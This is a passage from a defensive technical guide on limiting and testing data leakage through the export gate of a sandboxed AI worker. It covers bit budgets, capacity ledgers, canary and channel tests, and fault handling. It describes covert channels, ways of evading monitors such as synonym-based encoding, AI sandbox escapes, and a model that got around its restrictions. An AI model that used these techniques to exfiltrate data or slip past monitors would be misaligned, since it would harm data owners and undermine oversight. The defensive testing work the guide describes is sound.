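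If the worker has to read protected data and also has to write something for the client, the owner can still limit how many different outputs are possible. Suppose the worker may fill in only three fields: the main reason for the change in sales, the region to watch and the recommended action. Each field has eight permitted values, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible reports, and one run can carry at most:

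3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits

Counting a missing report as a 513th outcome adds less than 0.003 bits. If the recipient can also see when the report arrived, the timing adds more, so the gate has to release the report at a fixed time.

This limit counts everything the worker could say, so it holds even if nobody recognises a code. Leaking the 238-bit key takes at least 27 runs, since 26 runs can carry only 234 bits. At one report a week that takes about six months, but a job that runs every five minutes could leak the key in two and a quarter hours.

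Per-run maximums like GitHub's don't stop a slow leak, so the limit has to hold across runs. The gate should keep one running total for each secret and count every output that could depend on that secret, whichever worker produced it. Separate totals for each recipient are not enough if recipients can share what they receive, because two colleagues who get different reports need only 14 runs each to recover the secret together.

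If the gate stops after ten runs, it has released at most 90 bits, and the attacker still has to guess about 148 bits of the key. The owner can then replace the key and start the count again. A budget for personal records should never reset, because nobody can replace a patient's diagnosis.

How well a budget protects a secret depends on the secret's size. A leak of *b* bits can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing a secret on the first try by at most 2ᵇ. Nine bits make no practical difference to the chance of guessing the key, but they can raise the chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20, and a second run can reveal the rest of the PIN.

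### Metere's ledger

Metere's monitor keeps a budget for each destination, which he calls a capacity ledger. It works like a bucket of tokens, each worth one bit of hidden data. The entropy scanner estimates how many bits each message could hide and removes that many tokens. The bucket refills at a fixed rate. When it is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

Suppose a bucket holds 60 bits and gains two a day. If the estimates were right, at most 60 + 2*t* bits could leak in *t* days. Up to 120 bits could leak in a month and the whole key in about three months, so replacing the key every month would keep it safe. A refilling bucket works poorly for customer records because the total leak can grow without limit over time.

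Metere deliberately sets the estimates too high. For example, the scanner counts a Base64 block of *n* characters as 6*n* bits, the most it can hold, even if the block is an ordinary attachment. Overestimating is the safer error, but it means that harmless files can use up the budget.

However, the estimates are upper bounds only for encodings the scanner recognises. The scanner measures how random a text looks, whether it compresses and whether it contains encoded blocks. A message hidden in a sentence's choice of synonyms shows none of these signs, so the ledger may deduct little or nothing for it. Metere claims that the ledger also bounds unknown encodings of sensitive data. That seems too strong, because the ledger can only deduct what the scanner has measured.

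A true upper bound on how much information free text can carry is easy to calculate but rarely useful. A report of 3,000 characters, each from a set of 64, can carry 18,000 bits, enough for 75 copies of the key. If the gate counted that many bits for every report, it would have to stop at the first one.

Attackers can also try to get more buckets by having the worker send each message to a new address, since every address starts with a full bucket. Metere caps the ledger's size, but only to keep invented destinations from filling the computer's memory. The gate should fix the list of recipients before the task and treat all of one person's addresses as a single recipient.

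### Letting trusted code write the artifact

Trusted code has to turn the three fields, with eight possible values each, into sentences that a client can read, much as the chart program in the running example draws a picture from a few settings. The worker submits a specification containing only three choices, such as "reason 3, region 2, action 5". The gate checks that each number is in range. A program outside the sandbox then writes the text and inserts the sales figures from the original table, so the recipient sees a normal-looking page.

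The next table compares this with other ways to produce the client's report.

| Method | Customer data the report could hide | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The worker reads the customer file and writes freely, with a ledger | As much as fits in the text without the scanner noticing | Some harmless messages arrive late or not at all |
| The worker writes freely but never sees the customer file | None | Any point that needs customer data |
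| The worker reads the customer file and fills in three fields | 9 bits | Free prose and unexpected findings |
| Trusted code runs a fixed query and writes fixed text | Only the approved answers | The worker's judgement about the data |

For most client reports, keeping the customer file away from the worker seems best, because it inconveniences the user least and the worker then has no customer data to hide in the report. The three fields make sense when the worker needs protected data to make a judgement, for example when it reads complaints from named customers to decide what caused a fall in sales.

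A small specification can still leak data through the meaning of its permitted values. If "a major customer left" is one of the eight reasons, the worker can reveal that to the client in only three bits by choosing it. The owner has to check that the client is allowed to learn every permitted value and anything it could infer from combinations of the three fields.

Fixed lists also force the worker to choose the nearest answer when none is right. An extra value, "other", can send the case to an analyst allowed to see the customer file, who writes that part by hand. If the client can tell which reports an analyst wrote, "other" counts as a ninth value, which raises that field's capacity from 3 to about 3.2 bits. The analyst should write from the source data and not copy the worker's suggested wording, because copying it would give the worker back all the choices that the fields removed.

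## Testing the boundary

The nine-bit limit on the three-field report holds only if the gate blocks everything else. A bug in the page template or an overlooked log could leak far more. The owner should therefore test the installed boundary before trusting it with real data.

### Writing down the claim

A test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. It should name the protected data, the recipients, what the attacker knows and controls, and how many bits may get through. Suppose the client receives the three-field report, a chart that the gate redraws from 192 possible settings, and a CSV file that the gate writes itself. The worker can then choose between 512 × 192 = 98,304 deliveries, or cause no delivery at all:

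log₂ 98,305 ≈ 16.6 bits

The owner could claim that the client can learn at most 17 bits about the customer table and the key from one delivery, even if the client wrote the worker's instructions and knows exactly how the gate works. At 16.6 bits per delivery, leaking the key takes 15 deliveries. If the owner replaces the key after every five deliveries, an attacker learns at most 83 bits of each key.

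The result of a boundary test depends heavily on what kind of attacker, if any, it includes. Half of the 1,000 scenarios in the benchmark by El Yagoubi and colleagues have no attacker. In a quarter, the attacker controls web pages or documents that the agents read, and in the rest the attacker has taken over a tool or an agent. An owner who tested only without an attacker would learn about careless leaks but not about data hidden in codes. Metere assumes an attacker who knows the defence and picks an encoding to evade it, but can't change the monitor's code, settings or keys. This assumption seems right for an export gate too, since designs rarely stay secret for long.

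NIST's control on covert channels, SC-31, covers listing the channels and estimating their bandwidth, and it has three optional enhancements. The first two, given in Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, are to test some of the channels to see which an attacker could exploit, and to reduce the channels' bandwidth to set values. The third, in SPARTA's *SC-31(3)*, is to measure the bandwidth in the system's operational environment. NIST lets the organisation choose the permitted values, so a company could comply by setting a limit of a million bits a day. An assessor should ask how the limit compares with the size of the smallest secret.

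According to the guidance that CSF Tools reproduces, developers are best placed to find where covert channels might arise. So the people who built the gate should help list the channels, though someone else should probably run the tests.

### Keeping the test safe

The tester should use the same software versions, settings and size limits as the real service. For example, a tester who ran Metere's monitor in its default mode would learn little about how it performs when every stage is enforcing.

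Tests should use only fake data, and the owner should control every account and server that receives it. A successful attack in a test does leak data, so using real records would cause a real incident. Wang and Zhang (2026) built a suitable test environment for *AgentPrivArena*. They run their own copies of six services, including email, team chat and a calendar, on a closed local network. Before each task they fill the services with invented records and start a fresh agent, and afterwards they delete both.

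The test environment can fail too. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI models can break out of a container, a common lightweight sandbox. The researchers put each container inside a virtual machine to confine any model that escaped. During development, models found four unintended ways out, two of which used the virtual machine's default login details. The test environment therefore shouldn't contain any real data. For outside tools that it hasn't reviewed, Anthropic similarly advises running them on fake data first.

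### Canary tests

In a canary test, the tester fills the workspace with unique fake values, called canaries, lets the worker do its task, and searches everything that comes out for those values. Each run should have its own canaries, so that one found months later can be traced to its run.

Different canaries detect different kinds of copying. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits methods for keeping a model's input private, uses random strings of 64 hexadecimal digits, false statements and strings of rare word fragments. A random string is easy to find and can't occur by accident, but a worker has no reason to paraphrase it. A false statement can reveal paraphrasing. For example, if the fake customer file says that Northgate Hospital owns a vineyard in Chile, any mention of Chilean wine in the client's report is suspicious. El Yagoubi and colleagues also use fake card numbers with valid check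 digits, because some detectors ignore numbers that fail the check.

Searching only for exact markers misses most leaks. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' validation test, this kind of search found 8% of leaks, with no false alarms. Adding patterns for known formats raised this to 18%. Adding a language model to judge paraphrases raised it to 93%, but the detector then flagged 4.8% of harmless passages. Finding an exact marker outside the boundary is therefore very strong evidence of a leak, but failing to find one is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

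The tester has to search more than the visible document. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) examined the source files that researchers upload with their papers. In several cases, the researchers had removed credentials from the visible manuscript but left them in logs, backups or other files in the same archive. The tester should unpack every released file and also search file names, metadata, error messages and anything sent to an outside logging service.

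Network traffic needs a separate check because an agent can send data through a tool call and then produce an answer that shows no sign of the leak. *Silent Egress* (2026) counts leaks in recorded traffic for this reason. In the running example, the worker should connect only to its language model, so any other connection fails the test, even if the tester can't read the data it carried.

Some canaries are documents that send their owner a network signal when someone opens them. Raz and colleagues point out that these fail when a service strips active content or blocks outgoing signals. An export gate should strip active content, so the absence of a signal doesn't show whether the document leaked.

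The tester needs to run the task with an ordinary worker and with one told to leak the canaries any way it can. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) compares strong attack prompts with harmless controls and finds that high leakage through two tool channels depended on the attack, so testing only ordinary tasks would have made those channels look safe.

### Paired runs

In a paired run, the tester runs the same task twice, changes only the secret, and compares what the gate releases. This can reveal a leak even if the tester doesn't know what it looks like. The comparison is simple for the CSV file because the gate writes it from the sales table, so the files from two runs with different keys should match byte for byte. Any difference means that something other than the sales table affects the file, and the tester has to find out what.

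Prose is harder to compare because a language model can write different reports even when nothing has changed. The tester has to run the task many times with each key and look for differences too large to be luck. Suppose a freely written report mentions the northern region first in 32 of 50 runs with key A, but only 20 of 50 with key B. To estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap this large, the tester can shuffle the 100 reports, split them into two random groups of 50, and repeat this thousands of times. The random groups differ by at least this much about 3% of the time.

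That looks suspicious if the tester had planned to check only this feature. But a tester who compared 100 features would expect about three differences of this size from luck alone. The tester can guard against this by rechecking the suspicious features on new runs. Small effects also take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55%, the tester needs roughly 1,600 runs with each key.

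Each pair compares only two secrets, so a worker that leaks the key's first character will pass if both keys start with the same character. The tester should use many different pairs, including some whose keys differ in only one character.

Paired runs can't show that free prose is safe, because perfectly secure steganography would make the two sets of reports look alike to anyone without the attacker's key. Paired runs are most useful for checking files that the gate writes by fixed rules and for catching careless workers.

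### Channel tests

A channel test checks whether the gate destroys a particular hiding method. The tester writes one program that hides random bits in a file and another that tries to recover them after the file has gone through the gate. Metere's 15 encoders for text, pictures and sound are a reasonable starting list, but an owner should add encoders for the choices that the gate's formats allow, such as quotation marks in a CSV file or the order of its rows.

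The tester then has to turn the recovered bits into a capacity. *Mutual information* measures how much the received bit Y reveals about the hidden bit X:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is how often x goes in and y comes out, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. If the received bit is independent of the hidden one, p(x,y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. If a random bit always arrives intact, the mutual information is one bit.

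When zeros and ones are equally common and equally likely to arrive wrong, the formula depends only on the share *a* of bits that the receiver gets right:

I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

For a = 0.75, this gives 1 − 0.311 − 0.5, or about 0.19 bits per position. One bit plane of the chart has 3,145,728 positions, so it can still carry about 590,000 bits, enough for 371 customer records or nearly 2,500 copies of the key. The attacker has to spread the data over many positions with an error-correcting code, but such codes are standard.

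| Share of bits recovered | Information per position | Information in the whole chart |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 50.6% | 0.0001 bits | about 330 bits |
| 55% | 0.007 bits | about 23,000 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | about 590,000 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit | 3,145,728 bits |

A gate that scrubs only half the positions can leave much of the hidden data readable. In one of Metere's tests, a stronger treatment was applied to a random half of the colour values, and the receiver still recovered 75.5% of the bits the treatment was meant to destroy. The leak is worse if the receiver can tell which positions the gate left alone, because it can then read half of the chart's positions without error and recover almost 1.6 million bits. A 100-kilobyte size limit would block this chart, since data packed so densely doesn't compress, but nearly a thousand records could leak if the owner relied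 on scrubbing alone.

### Estimating small leaks

Estimates of mutual information from a limited sample come out too high on average, because chance makes unrelated bits look slightly related. Metere therefore applies the Miller–Madow correction. For a table with *r* possible inputs, *c* observed outputs and *N* test bits, he subtracts:

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

He treats a negative result as zero. For ordinary bits, r and c are both 2, so with 1,000 test bits the correction is about 0.0007 bits, which adds up to about 2,300 bits over the whole chart. Without the correction, a completely closed channel could seem to have room for nine keys.

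The correction removes the average error but not the random error in a particular sample, so the true value may be above zero even when the corrected estimate is zero. With Metere's default image setting, recovery of the lowest bit was 50.6%, which he reasonably treats as guessing. If that were the true rate, however, the chart could carry the whole key. Measuring recovery to within 0.6 percentage points would take about 27,000 test bits.

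Comparing one bit at a time can also miss a leak. Suppose a faulty cleaner inverts every hidden bit in half of the files, chosen at random. Each received bit is right half the time, so its mutual information with the sent bit is zero. But if the sender always puts a 1 first, the receiver can tell whether the cleaner inverted the file and read all the other bits correctly. The tester should also check whether the receiver can recover whole messages, using a decoder that someone has tried to improve after seeing the gate's output.

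### Fault tests

If any part of the gate crashes, hangs or returns nonsense, the gate must release nothing. Metere describes how this can fail in software that runs security checks as plug-ins. The host program ignores plug-in errors so that one faulty plug-in can't stop all messages, so a check that signals danger by raising an error would let the message through. His monitor avoids this by turning an error from an enforcing stage into an explicit order to block.

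The tester should cause each of these faults on purpose, using a file that contains a canary:

| Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The parser crashes on a damaged file | No delivery |
| The scanner stops, or returns an empty verdict | No delivery |
| A check runs past its time limit | No delivery, even if the check later approves the file |
| The list of rules or protected values is missing | The gate refuses to start |
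| A file changes between the check and the release | The hashes differ, so no delivery |
| The gate restarts halfway through a delivery | No partial delivery, and every check starts again |
| The sandbox crashes before the worker finishes | No delivery of whatever files exist |

The sandbox crash is a realistic case. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models much more time to escape, some models broke the sandbox while trying. The sandbox had stopped responding in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failed attempts.

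The tester should also check that the recipient sees the same thing after every fault. Otherwise, a worker could signal by choosing which fault to cause.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a hostile worker makes 300 independent attempts and no canary gets out. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

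p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If no run leaks, dividing three by the number of runs gives an approximate upper bound on the leak rate, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean runs. Even a 1% leak rate may be too high. A job that runs every five minutes makes 288 deliveries a day, so at that rate it would leak nearly three times a day.

The 300 attempts also have to be independent. If the tester sends the same file 300 times through a gate that always applies the same rules, the results count as only one attempt. Varying the wording of the task while using the same encoder isn't much better.

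The bound applies only to the kinds of attempt that the tester made. An attacker doesn't pick encodings at random from the test set, and can learn from each failure. Marchand and colleagues warn that failure at a given computing budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. They first gave each model five attempts per task, and no model solved a task on the two hardest levels. By the formula above, no success in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%. Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once, with 40 times the computing budget per attempt.

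Prompt injection tests show that attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. Anthropic reports a success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of about 0.1% for single attempts and 5–6% after 100 adaptive ones. Repetition alone could explain this rise, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Independent attempts would have reached 99%, so some targets seem to resist however often the attacker tries.

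Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios that tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. If each scenario is an independent trial, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

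All these injection figures measure how often an attacker can take control of the model, not whether a gate would then stop the data. A boundary test should start with a worker that already obeys the attacker, so that every attempt tests the gate.

To make the test more like a real attack, the owner can hire people to attack the gate, give them its design and show them the result of each attempt. A strong AI model can do some of the attacking cheaply, since many of Marchand and colleagues' shorter escape attempts cost around a dollar. The report should state how many attempts and how much time the attackers had, because "three people who knew the design tried for two weeks and leaked nothing" is more informative than a percentage.

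### What published benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks of data leakage by agents examine messages. Wang and Zhang score the agent's final action, such as an email or post, on 389 tasks. An action counts as a leak if at least two of three language models judge that it disclosed a protected item. The five agents tested leaked in 33% to 59% of tasks. Telling them to respect privacy lowered the average leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%. Adding an audit by a second model, which could pass, generalise or block each piece of information, lowered it to 17.8%.

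That is a large improvement, but agents still leaked in about one task in six with the audit. The audit also checks meaning, so it offers little protection against a covert channel.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews benchmarks for isolation, including SandboxEval, which runs untrusted code in a test system and checks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) inspects delivered files most closely, although it isn't a security benchmark. It grades financial spreadsheets made by AI agents and marks them down for hidden sheets, hidden rows, white text on a white background and links to other workbooks.

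| Benchmark | What counts as a success or failure | Does it examine delivered files? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPrivArena, by Wang and Zhang | The final action discloses a protected item | No, only the content of the action |
| AgentLeak, by El Yagoubi and colleagues | A channel contains a field the task doesn't need | It can record them, but the large-scale results leave them out |
| *Silent Egress* | Sensitive data appears in network traffic | No |
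| SandboxEscapeBench, by Marchand and colleagues | The model reads a secret file outside its container | No |
| SandboxEval | Code leaks data, changes files or reaches the network | It looks for unauthorised changes to files |
| *MBABench-2.0* | The workbook meets a list of quality rules | Yes, but not for protected data |

SkillSafetyBench is closer to what an export gate needs because its scripts can search finished deliverables for leaked content. None of these benchmarks measures how many bits get through a gate. A good score on SandboxEscapeBench would suggest that the worker can't bypass the gate by breaking out of the sandbox, though the benchmark uses only known weaknesses that its designers planted. An owner can use SandboxEscapeBench to test the sandbox but will have to write most of the gate's tests.

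### Measuring the cost

A gate that blocks everything passes every leak test, so the tester also has to measure how the gate affects legitimate work. The best test set is a few hundred past deliverables that the owner knows are harmless. The tester sends them through the gate and records how many it blocks, how many it damages and how long each takes.

Features that can hide data are common in honest files. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) examined 2,229 real office files and found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents. Among the spreadsheets, 6% had a hidden sheet and 5% had a hidden row. More than half of the Word documents had a footer, and most presentations had speaker notes. A detector that flagged every file with such a feature would flag most harmless files.

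Rebuilding the files avoids those alarms but can damage the content. If the rebuilding program copies only the main text, it drops the footer from 56% of the Word documents, and a footer may hold a legal notice. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a displayed value differed materially from the stored one, so copying only the displayed values could change a later calculation. The tester should compare every number before and after, and ask a few recipients to use the rebuilt files in their normal work.

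Agents that protect data by saying less are less useful. *CI-Work* (2026) gives agents office tasks that mix sensitive entries with entries the recipient needs. Agents that conveyed more of the useful content also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. The trade-off can be smaller. In Wang and Zhang's test, the average helpfulness score was 2.59 out of 3 with the audit and 2.60 without it. For an export gate, the tester should report blocked files and leaks together, at the same settings.

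The longest delays matter more than the average, since one large file may hold up a meeting. If the gate releases files at fixed times to hide timing signals, the tester should count that wait as part of the delay.

### Acceptance criteria for the sales report

The tester can easily test part of the running example completely. The gate can produce only 512 reports and 192 charts, so the tester can generate all 704 instead of a sample. The other limits in the table are suggestions, and an owner with more sensitive data could set stricter ones.

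| Test | Amount | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| All permitted reports and charts | 704 settings, each run twice | Both runs give identical files, and each file reveals only what the client may learn |
| Settings outside the lists | 1,000 malformed or out-of-range requests | The gate refuses every one |
| Canaries, with a hostile worker | 300 varied attempts | No canary appears in any released file, file name, outside log or network record |
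| Paired runs for the CSV file | 100 runs with each of two keys | All 200 files match byte for byte |
| Channel tests | Every listed carrier, with at least 30,000 test bits each | Recovery is no better than guessing, and no whole message survives |
| Fault tests | Each fault ten times | Nothing leaves, and the recipient can't tell the faults apart |
| Budget | Six deliveries in a row with the same key | The gate refuses the sixth |
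| Harmless deliveries | 200 past sales reports | The gate blocks at most four, and every sales figure is correct |
| Delay | The same 200 | At least 190 are ready within ten minutes |

The customer table needs its own limit, which should never reset. At 16.6 bits a week, a year of reports could leak about 860 bits, or roughly half a customer record. If that is too much, the owner has to keep the table out of the workspace.

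### When to test again

A result applies to the version that the tester examined. The owner should repeat the affected tests after any of these events:

- a new AI model, even if the supplier calls it a minor update
- a change to the gate's code, parsers, rules or size limits
- a new file format, tool, network permission or recipient
- new kinds of protected data in the workspace
- a newly published hiding method or sandbox escape
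- a leak, or a fault that the gate handled wrongly

A newer model can be worse at attacking the boundary than an older one. Marchand and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for GPT-5. The owner can't tell from the version number whether a new model will be better or worse at escaping, so it is safer to repeat the hostile-worker tests whenever the model changes. A small set of canary tests should also run every week, even without a known change, because somebody may have altered a setting without telling anyone.

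### When a canary appears outside

The owner needs records to trace an escaped canary. For every delivery, the gate should log the recipient, the time, the hash of each file, the result of each check, and the versions of the model and the gate. It should keep the snapshot of the worker's original files for a limited period. A separate list, which the worker can't read, should record which canary was in which workspace.

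When a canary turns up, the owner can respond as follows.

1. Stop all releases through that gate, and preserve the logs and snapshots before anything overwrites them.
2. Use the canary to identify the workspace and the task. Check whether a person copied it out by hand, since that needs a different remedy.
3. Assume that the real data stored near the canary has leaked too. Replace any keys and passwords at once, without waiting to learn how the leak happened.
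4. Search everything that the same recipient has received, then other deliveries from the same workspace. Try the encoding that hid the canary on older files.
5. Find out who received the file, ask them to delete it, and tell the people responsible for privacy and legal duties. Deletion may come too late, so it doesn't replace the third step.
6. Turn the leak into a new test, repair the gate, and run the whole acceptance plan again.

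Investigators should keep any malicious prompt out of places that other AI workers read, such as a chat channel open to the company's agents.

OpenAI did something similar after its long-running model got around its restrictions. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored only limited access once the safeguards had improved. It notes that replaying a task may not reproduce the bad behaviour, because the model's choices vary and the copied environment is imperfect. One clean replay therefore doesn't show that a repair worked. The owner should first test the repaired gate with the exact file that leaked, which removes the model's randomness, and then run the original task many times with new canaries.
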